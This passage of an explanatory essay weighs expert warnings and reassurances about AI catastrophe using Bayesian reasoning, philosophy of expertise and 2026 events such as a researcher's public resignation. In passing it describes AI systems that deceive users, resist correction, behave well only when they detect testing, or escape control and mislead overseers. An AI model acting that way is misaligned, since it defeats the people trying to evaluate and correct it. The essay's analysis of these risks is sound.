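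The question may also become neglected again, this time for lack of access. In the interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, researchers elsewhere will have less chance to examine the systems that matter most, even if they want to, and their silence will be even weaker evidence about the danger.

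## When is a dissenting expert's opinion evidence?

An expert's warning is evidence of a danger if she would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. This doesn't depend on how many colleagues agree with her, so a warning can be good evidence even if most of the field rejects it. Reassurance from nearly every expert can be worthless as evidence if they would have given it whether or not the danger was real.

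Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a credence in light of new evidence. A person multiplies the odds she previously gave a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is the odds she should now give the claim.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe if developers carry on as they are, and that 30% of AI experts would voice alarm if this danger were real and 10% if it were not. The reader asks one expert, picked at random, and she voices alarm. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the reader's probability rises to about 14%.

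In this example, alarmed experts are a minority whether or not the danger is real, yet one alarmed answer nearly triples the reader's credence in the danger. A calm answer changes it much less. 70% of experts would give a calm answer if the danger were real, and 90% would if it were not. The ratio is 0.78, so one calm answer lowers a credence of 5% to 3.9%. It takes more than four calm answers to cancel one alarmed answer.

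Following the majority can therefore mislead. If the reader asks 20 experts at random and 5 are alarmed, the calm ones outnumber them three to one. But her credence that the danger is real should rise to about 23%, because she would expect six alarmed experts if it were real and two if it were not. With three alarmed experts, her credence should fall to about 2%.

The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 25% of experts would be alarmed by a harmless technology, the ratio is 1.2 and one alarmed expert raises the credence from 5% to 6%. If 3% would be, the ratio is 10 and the credence rises to 34%. Nobody knows the true shares for AI. The share who would worry even if AI were safe is especially hard to guess. People who disagree about how seriously to take alarmed experts often disagree about that share without saying so.

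### Experts whom the press has picked

Readers seldom hear from an expert drawn at random. Suppose a journalist searches a thousand experts for the most alarmed one and interviews him. She has about 300 alarmed experts to choose from if the danger is real and about 100 if it isn't. She is practically certain to find one either way, so his alarm is almost no evidence of danger, even if he is as honest and well informed as an expert picked at random. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reader's credence should stay close to 5%.

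The table uses the same shares of 30% and 10%, and shows how the evidence weakens as the search widens.

| Experts searched | Chance of finding an alarmed one if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1.0 | 5% |

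The same goes for the most confident optimist a journalist can find. A television debate between the two extremes should barely change viewers' credences. Viewers who can judge the arguments for themselves are an exception, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who picked the speaker.

The best-known warning of 2026 reached the public through such a filter. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his post on X, where he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread had more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who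 thinks such predictions are irresponsible.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes Coxon as one of hundreds of similar researchers in Silicon Valley's AI companies, and reports that people at AI safety nonprofits quickly amplified his statements. With that many researchers and a network ready to publicize their warnings, at least one was likely to resign in public alarm whether or not the danger was real. The mere fact that Coxon is alarmed should therefore change a reader's estimate of the danger very little.

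Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private. If that is right, alarm is more common inside the laboratories than their public statements suggest, and how common it is matters far more than the fact that one person is alarmed. But his evidence is his memory of conversations with people he happened to know, and frightening conversations are easier to remember than dull ones. He also said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, so he was not claiming that everyone there shared this fear.

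An open letter can give better information about how many experts hold a view. The Los Angeles Times reports that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including co-founders, signed one in July 2026 urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. To judge how much weight the signatures deserve, a reader would need to know how many employees had the chance to sign and declined. An anonymous poll of all staff would give even better information.

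### Experts who follow other experts

If the reader picks three experts at random and all three are alarmed, her credence should depend on whether they reached their views independently. If they did, their likelihood ratios of 3 multiply to 27, the odds become 27 to 19, and her credence rises from 5% to about 59%. If the second and third are only repeating what the first told them, her credence should stay at the 14% she reached after hearing the first.

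In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between disagreeing specialists, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proved that blind followers add no evidence for their leader's opinion. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The likelihood ratio for the guru and one follower together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which is how many times more likely the follower is to agree with the guru if the guru is right than if he is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1, and adding a thousand such followers leaves the combined ratio unchanged.

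Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds no evidence if that percentage is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Most real cases lie between the follower and the independent witness. Suppose that the second and third experts, after hearing the first, would each also raise the alarm 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Each of their warnings then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and the three warnings together raise the reader's credence to about 22%. This is much closer to the 14% for followers than to the 59% for independent witnesses.

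Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can deserve extra weight. She may form it without relying on the first expert, for instance by running her own experiment. Or she may hear his reasons, look for objections he had not considered, and agree with him because the objections fail. Both ways give her a chance to notice an error that he missed.

Worries about AI have mostly spread in the second way, if they have spread independently at all. Klainerman traces the extinction warnings to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who adopted I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make. The Los Angeles Times credits Yudkowsky with popularising the safety concerns. A researcher's agreement with these writers is some evidence that they are right if the researcher read them, tried hard to refute them and failed, but very little if the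 researcher absorbed their conclusion from friends. The same applies to optimists, many of whom repeat LeCun's point that intelligent machines need not want to dominate.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a layperson may treat experts as independent and simply count them. Goldman disagreed, because experts in one field often share teachers, books and colleagues. He concluded that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. This is probably the best general defence of listening to minorities, but a minority gains no weight merely from being small, and small groups are often close-knit.

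#### Can a follower's agreement count for something?

David Coady objected in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt explain his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate, using the example of a weather forecaster. People who cannot predict the weather may still be good at recognising who can, perhaps because they remember whose forecasts came true. If several sensible people follow the same forecaster, a newcomer has some evidence that she is reliable, even though her followers would repeat any forecast she made.

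Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer first, or checked that Beth was good at logic, he used his own judgement and his agreement should count for something. If he copied blindly, Lackey thinks his opinion is worthless because he formed it irrationally, and no special principle about dependence is needed to explain why.

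Barnett accepts much of this but shows that dependence still matters. He asks whether an observer who knew Beth's answer and how Chad works could have predicted Chad's answer with certainty. If so, learning it adds no evidence. If Chad sometimes catches Beth's mistakes, the observer could not have been certain, so Chad's agreement adds some. When Chad has only checked Beth's general ability, the useful evidence is his good opinion of her, which the observer could learn even if Chad missed the exam.

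This also seems the right answer to Coady. An expert's following is evidence to a newcomer that she is worth listening to, but it adds much less for someone who already knows her record. In the AI debate, the credentials of the leading figures are public. A reader who knows that Hinton has a Nobel Prize and LeCun a Turing Award learns little more about either man's competence from how many people defer to him.

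People can also be dependent in Barnett's sense without having met. In his example, millions of people judge a chick's sex from its walk, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say a chick is male, an observer should be 90% confident that it is, just as if only one person had said so, because they are either all right or all wrong. AI researchers who extrapolate from the same graph or reason from the same analogy with earlier technologies are in a similar position.

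A spread of answers does not prove that the people giving them are independent. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it shows a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Even someone who knows Beth's answer can't predict Chad's with certainty, but his adds no evidence to hers because it depends only on her answer and the die. The safety leaders polled in February 2026 gave answers from 5% to 95%, so they were plainly not repeating an agreed figure, but that range does not show whether they had separate evidence.

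Independence does not automatically make a group reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises a proof by Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. The proof assumes that close-knit and autonomous groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Close-knit groups agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all of their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If Dellsén had instead assumed that the groups were equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the close-knit group's agreement would have been better evidence.

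Wright still values autonomy, because experts who think for themselves can challenge a hypothesis from more directions. That works only if they have different skills and knowledge, since ten identical experts would check the same evidence ten times. Agreement about AI among a machine-learning engineer, an economist and a computer-security specialist should therefore usually count for more than agreement among three engineers from one company.

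#### The warnings that followed Coxon's

Other prominent people soon backed Coxon. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods work, confirmed the warning within minutes. Two days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

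These three alarms are not independent, so the increase from 5% to 59% does not apply to them. Coxon's view came partly from the people around him. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotations from colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger and Christiano had worried about AI for years before Coxon wrote anything, so they were not following his lead, but anyone who knew their work could have predicted that they would support him. Christiano's statement that he now saw the risk in the very near term is more informative than his support, because it was a change in his opinion and therefore harder to predict.

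### 241 language models agree on 10%

The answers reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) are an extreme case of agreement without independence. In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about catastrophe. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% gave answers between 0% and 70%.

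Language models learn from largely the same public text, including surveys of experts and articles about them, so agreement among 241 models is less remarkable than it would be among 241 human experts who had reached their answers separately. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and he thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training. If he is right, the models would give answers of about 10% whether or not the danger was real. A reader who already knows what the experts think should barely change her estimate after seeing the first model's answer, and should not change it at all after seeing the other 240.

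The models can't simply have copied AI Impacts' latest median of 10%, because it was published in September 2026 and half the models were released before 5 March. But the 10% figure had already been published, for example as the 2023 median for catastrophe through loss of control.

One of Kauk's results is harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: about 7% for a typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), and about 13% for one costing $16. More capable models might represent AI systems' abilities more accurately, or they might just retain more of the literature on AI risk, in which worried writers are probably overrepresented. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published ones. Until someone does this, the models are a poor source of extra opinions,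 and people who ask a chatbot about AI risk may wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

### Who goes into safety research, and who stays in AI development?

People choose their careers partly because of what they already believe. Those who fear AI are more likely to enter safety research, and those who don't are more likely to keep building AI systems. This can make both groups' opinions less informative, even if everyone in them is honest.

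To extend the example, suppose that 1,000 people train in AI, and that two-thirds of the alarmed ones move into safety research while everyone else becomes a developer. If the danger is real, 300 are alarmed, so 200 become safety researchers and 100 of the 800 developers are alarmed. If it is not real, 100 are alarmed, so about 67 become safety researchers and 33 of the 933 developers are alarmed. Every safety researcher is alarmed in both cases, so the likelihood ratio for one safety researcher's alarm is 1. A calm developer's opinion is also weaker evidence than before, lowering the reader's credence from 5% to 4.6% instead of 3.9%.

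In this example, the number of safety researchers is more informative than their opinions, because there are three times as many if the danger is real as there are if it isn't. In practice, that number also depends on how much money donors and companies provide.

Safety researchers can reasonably reply to the objection that they entered the field already alarmed by pointing out that people who study a danger usually know most about it. Nobody dismisses volcanologists for having been interested in eruptions before they studied them. A sceptic who discounts every specialist on these grounds would have to rely on people who know less. The reply is strongest where research can change the researchers' minds. Suppose that, among researchers who entered the field alarmed, 90% are still alarmed after ten years if the danger is real, and 60% if it is not. Learning that a randomly chosen member of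 this group is still alarmed after ten years then raises a reader's credence that the danger is real from 5% to about 7%.

That calculation requires the opinions of people who stopped worrying. Many of them will have moved to other work, so a poll of current safety researchers would miss them. Following everyone who entered the field in a given year would give a much better idea of how studying the danger affects people's opinions, which a single survey such as Field's cannot show.

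An expert's change of mind is useful evidence because his earlier opinions cannot have drawn him to his new conclusion. The Los Angeles Times notes that Yudkowsky at first expected AI to be friendly. But converts attract attention, and a large field will produce some who turn pessimistic and some who turn optimistic, so a fair assessment would have to count both.

Selection also affects who works at the companies that build AI, though not always in the same direction. A developer who comes to think her work may kill everyone has a strong reason to leave, and each such departure makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average. But Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes and were racing because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. A company with that reputation may attract worried people.

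A survey of a Harvard audience shows how strong self-selection can be. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a public talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections in a conversation with him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Before the talk, the median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band. Researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

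Part of the difference came from the question, since the Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But the audience was also self-selected, because people had to give up an evening for a book whose title is about everyone dying. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll. Those who knew little about the arguments arrived with much the same estimates as those who knew a lot, which suggests that many came because they were already worried, before they had learned much about the arguments.

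After the event, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% band. The increase was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience selected itself and may have felt social pressure, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. A persuasive speaker could produce such a change whether or not he was right, so the answers given after the event are hardly better evidence about AI than those given before it.

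### Do sincerity and personal cost make a warning more credible?

Several critics think people at AI companies would warn of catastrophe even without good reason. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* that such arguments help leading laboratories "recruit certain types of folks". Others say alarm advertises the power of a company's products, or invites regulation that new competitors could not afford to meet. Some supporters of faster AI development have called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot to obtain rules that favour the largest companies.

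If the critics are right about some speakers, the warnings are weaker evidence. Suppose that, besides the experts who are truly alarmed, another 20% voice alarm to help their careers or companies, whether or not the danger is real. Then 50% would voice alarm if the danger were real and 30% if it were not. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.67, and one alarmed expert raises the reader's credence from 5% to 8% instead of 14%. If every warning were marketing, the ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 5% rather than fall, because a selfish motive for warning of a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent.

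Personal sacrifice is some evidence against the plot theory, because people seldom give up much to say what they don't believe. Coxon gave up his job and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would hurt his former employer. He insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". According to the profile in the Hindustan Times, he said that he decided to leave on his own and only then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. The profile does not state the value of what he gave up, and he gained worldwide attention, though he said that the response surprised him. On balance, it looks much more likely that he meant what he wrote than that the warning was part of a plot.

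Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less. But he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to find one, which would be unlikely to attract cautious customers. He also said the risk from present models is low. Coxon said much the same on CNN, adding that he feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Someone who only wanted to exaggerate the power of today's products would probably not have made that distinction.

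Proof that a speaker is sincere can raise the reader's credence in the example from 8% back to 14%, but no higher. The 30% and 10% figures already describe honest experts, a tenth of whom would be alarmed even if the danger did not exist. In 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller left crops in their fields because they expected the world to end that October, which showed that they believed it but not that it was true.

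A financial interest in keeping quiet makes silence weaker evidence, but it need not make a warning stronger evidence. Suppose that two-thirds of alarmed company employees say nothing because they fear for their jobs. Then 10% speak out if the danger is real and 3.3% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio for a warning is still 3, while silence lowers a credence of 5% only to 4.7%. A warning against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight only if fear silences mainly the people with weaker reasons for alarm. That is plausible, since those who are surest have the most reason to risk their jobs, but people can also be very sure for bad reasons.

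Interests can also distort opinions that people hold sincerely. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Researchers could have contributed to this gap without lying, by designing trials that suited the drug or reading unclear results generously, and companies may have sponsored only the drugs that already looked promising. Goldman warns that a whole field can develop such a bias, for instance by overstating its results to attract funding, and that outsiders will find that bias hard to detect.

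Both sides of the AI debate have a financial interest in what they predict. Safety organisations raise money more easily when people are frightened, and AI companies raise it more easily when investors expect their products to be profitable and safe. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that most AI systems run on, said that he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. He may well believe that, but the head of such a company would probably say so whether or not the danger was real, so his reassurance should hardly lower anyone's estimate of the danger. His interest in giving it is no reason to raise that estimate either.

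## Who counts as an expert on an outcome without precedent?

An expert's honest, independent opinion is useful only if she knows something that bears on the question. If people learn nothing from a career in AI about whether AI will end in catastrophe, their warnings and reassurances should not change how likely anyone thinks catastrophe is.

In *Experts*, Goldman says an expert must hold a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and be able to use it to answer new questions correctly. Knowing slightly more than everyone else is not enough if nearly everyone is wrong. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence, the arguments and the opinions of leading researchers, even if her own conclusions are mistaken. Many people are experts on AI catastrophe in this sense, including safety researchers and well-read critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. Field's results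 on instrumental convergence suggest that many machine-learning researchers probably are not. It is much harder to tell whether anyone is an expert in the stronger sense.

### Five ways to choose between experts

*Experts* lists five kinds of evidence that a novice, who cannot judge a subject herself, might use to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

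A novice often cannot judge the arguments directly, because only specialists can check many of the premises, which Goldman calls esoteric. But she can watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection while the other leaves serious ones unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that a speaker has practised.

Readers can judge arguments about AI catastrophe directly more easily than arguments on most subjects, because some of the premises require no specialist knowledge. An ordinary reader can form a sensible opinion on whether rival companies would all stop at once, or whether people could easily switch off a system that thousands of businesses relied on. Watching experts debate helps less than it would in medicine, because neither side can run the decisive experiment. Both can therefore nearly always find another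 reply, and an untested reply may show ingenuity rather than knowledge.

The number of experts on each side means little unless we know how independent they are, and both sides have interests that could bias them. In Goldman's account, credentials certify that someone has mastered the methods and facts that established authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that someone can build and test learning systems. No authority can certify people in predicting what such systems will do to civilisation, because there are no agreed methods for doing so. The highest honours don't settle the matter either, since Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about the risk of extinction.

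Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone who knows astronomy can say today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. A novice who repeatedly sees astronomers get such predictions right can infer that they know something, even if she never learns their methods.

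Forecasts of human extinction cannot build up a record like this. If one came true, nobody would be left to check it, and survival would not refute a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance, since that forecaster also thought survival was likely. Experts do have records on smaller and earlier questions, such as when AI would pass a certain test, but a novice has to decide how far success on those questions is evidence of good judgment about extinction.

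### When does experience produce good judgement?

Psychologists used to disagree about whether experienced professionals judge well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced much of the disagreement to the professions they studied. Researchers who studied decisions mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found their judgement poor, while those who studied thinking mostly looked at experts in stable subjects such as physics and were impressed. In Shanteau's review, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts performed well, but stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly.

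Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying its successes in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only if their surroundings are regular enough to contain dependable clues and they can learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it. Kahneman and Klein describe long-range political forecasters, who don't meet both conditions, as working in a "zero-validity environment".

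Feeling sure is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling sure. Yudkowsky's near-certainty and Huang's zero per cent are therefore weak evidence of how much either man knows.

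The two conditions can be applied to the main groups who give opinions on AI catastrophe:

- **Machine-learning researchers** often find out within days or weeks whether a change to a model improved it, which should make them good at predicting the next experiment. They get no such feedback about effects on society over decades. Even their collective judgement of future abilities has been unstable. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys only a year apart.
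- **Safety researchers** can test whether today's models deceive their users or resist correction. They cannot practise on a system more capable than the people overseeing it, and that is the case that matters most.
- **Forecasters** can practise on hundreds of questions that events settle within months or a few years. This may teach them useful habits, such as not overreacting to the news, but they get no feedback on a catastrophe late in the century.
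- **Laboratory staff** see new systems before the public does and know which precautions their company skipped. On those matters, they resemble the eyewitnesses with whom Goldman compares experts, and they deserve more trust than an eminent outsider. Having been at the scene does not help a witness to predict what will happen ten years later.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if an AI model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, each successful test makes safety researchers more confident in a method that does not work. Conversely, researchers who design tests to provoke bad behaviour will see a lot of it,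 and may overestimate how common it is elsewhere.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also reason reliably about events that nobody has seen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had never seen an atmosphere burn, but they could judge the danger well because other physicists had tested most of the theory they used, piece by piece, in laboratories. There is no comparably well-tested theory of how goals form in an AI system during training, or of how governments respond to a new kind of threat. An expert's gut feeling about the probability of AI catastrophe therefore deserves little weight, and her reasons deserve more weight the closer they stay to what people have tested.

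### Who knows about each part of the problem?

A standard way to use experts on a complicated question is to divide it into simpler ones. *Expert Judgments*, a set of Penn State teaching notes, recommends this, along with choosing experts from several disciplines. A catastrophe in which people lose control of AI involves at least four questions, and different people know about each.

| Question | Who has relevant knowledge | What they lack |
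|---|---|---|
| What will AI systems be able to do? | Machine-learning researchers, laboratory staff, people who measure AI performance | A tested way to predict abilities many years ahead |
| Can people control what the systems aim for? | Safety researchers, machine-learning researchers, computer-security specialists | Experience with systems more capable than their overseers |
| How will companies and governments respond? | Political scientists, economists, historians, regulators | Regular patterns that support long-range forecasts |
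| Would the damage become permanent? | Specialists in epidemics, weapons, infrastructure and food supply | Any past case of people facing a more capable opponent that was not human |

Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that developers will build systems capable of causing a catastrophe. If they do, she gives a 20% chance that people will fail to control the systems' aims. If that happens too, she gives a 50% chance that institutions will fail to contain the problem, and then a 50% chance that the damage will be permanent. Multiplying the four, she puts the chance of catastrophe by this route at 4%.

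Now suppose machine-learning researchers persuade her to raise the first figure from 80% to 95%. The total rises only to 4.75%. But if the first figure stays at 80% and the chance of failing to control the systems could be anything from 2% to 80%, the total ranges from 0.4% to 16%. With these numbers, the best-informed group's knowledge hardly affects the answer, and most of the uncertainty comes from a question on which nobody has the right experience.

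Someone still has to make an overall judgement after the problem is divided up. The four probabilities depend on each other, because a system that could escape its developers' control could probably also mislead the institutions meant to contain it. Four experts who each estimated one part separately could easily miss this, making their combined estimate too low. The calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe. Estimating the risk that people deliberately use an obedient AI to seize power or release a disease would require different questions.

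### Experts who judge outside their field

In his 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such benefit.

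Kahneman and Klein describe a milder version of the problem within single professions. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. His success at one task makes him confident about the other, and neither he nor his clients can easily see where his skill ends. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm.

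Scientists who predict an AI catastrophe go beyond their expertise. Hinton's work on neural networks helps him judge what AI systems may be able to do, but a warning that they could kill everyone within about ten years also depends on how governments, companies and armed forces act. Coxon's work on pretraining would have shown him how quickly models were improving, but not how states behave in a crisis. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe, and that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. He is better qualified to make the first claim because it concerns his own job, whereas judging the second also requires knowledge of politics and much else.

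Scientists who offer reassurance speak outside their fields just as often. LeCun's argument that intelligent machines need not want to dominate relies partly on a claim about human evolution, which is a matter for biologists and psychologists. Huang knows a great deal about chips, but his promise of a zero per cent chance of doom would require near-perfect knowledge of all four questions. Klainerman, a mathematician, is at least as far from his own subject as most of the people he criticises.

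An optimist could in principle avoid trespassing more easily than a pessimist. To confidently predict catastrophe by the route in the table, a pessimist needs a view on every question, whereas an optimist could confidently predict safety by proving that just one of the steps cannot happen. A computer scientist who could show that nobody will ever build sufficiently capable systems would not need to know any politics. But LeCun expects engineers to build very capable systems and keep them safe, so he also needs to be right about how companies behave under pressure.

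Ballantyne recognises that some questions belong to several fields, so anyone trained in only one has to trespass on the others to answer them. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is one of these questions. The charge of trespassing is therefore a reason to discount the parts of an expert's opinion outside her own subject, whichever side she is on, and to pay more attention to the parts inside it. The charge also has less force where there is no established field. An outsider writing about how to control a superintelligence is not ignoring anything comparable to the thousands of trials that an outsider ignores when contradicting cancer specialists.

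### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

A more radical view is that nobody knows enough to put a useful number on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

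An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

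A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also estimate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

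That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Even an excellent forecasting record is not enough reason to trust an unexplained judgement on a very different subject. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would not make the landing believable.

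They add that a forecaster's record cannot show whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. If the two forecast different sets of events, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one would score better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

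These figures make the problem look harder than it is, because an examiner could test forecasters only on rare events instead of on such a mixture. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and her figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to identify someone who habitually gives 1% to one-in-a-million events. But those events would have nothing to do with AI, so the much stronger objection, that skill may not carry over from one subject to another, still stands.

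Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high, such as self-selection among AI researchers and forecasters. They mention in a footnote that there are also reasons the estimates may be too low, but they find these less persuasive and do not discuss them. They think that people who want governments to restrict AI have to justify their figures, and that their opponents do not have the same burden. Because the essay examines errors in only one direction, it cannot show that the estimates are too high on balance.

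They kept to this position a year later in *AI as Normal Technology*. They object to the available evidence, not to giving probabilities for unique events, and they accept that better evidence could in theory remove the objection. They are willing to use forecasts of when AI will reach particular milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on those. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagreed with them and argued that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful even in policy.

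### Is there a field of experts on transformative AI?

Someone can agree that there are no established experts and still take the danger seriously. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky estimated a better than 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future, would arrive by 2036. He also acknowledged that "no 'field' of experts" was devoted to such questions. No job or qualification covers all the subjects they involve, which include some neuroscience to compare AI models with brains, economics to judge whether the economy could suddenly grow much faster, and history to learn from earlier waves of excitement about AI.

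Karnofsky did not want to leave the forecasts to AI researchers alone. He compared that to asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a separate skill. He also doubted that universities were the natural place for the work. Estimating when transformative AI will arrive is more like predicting who will win an election than like studying how governments work, and academics are mostly rewarded for the second kind of work.

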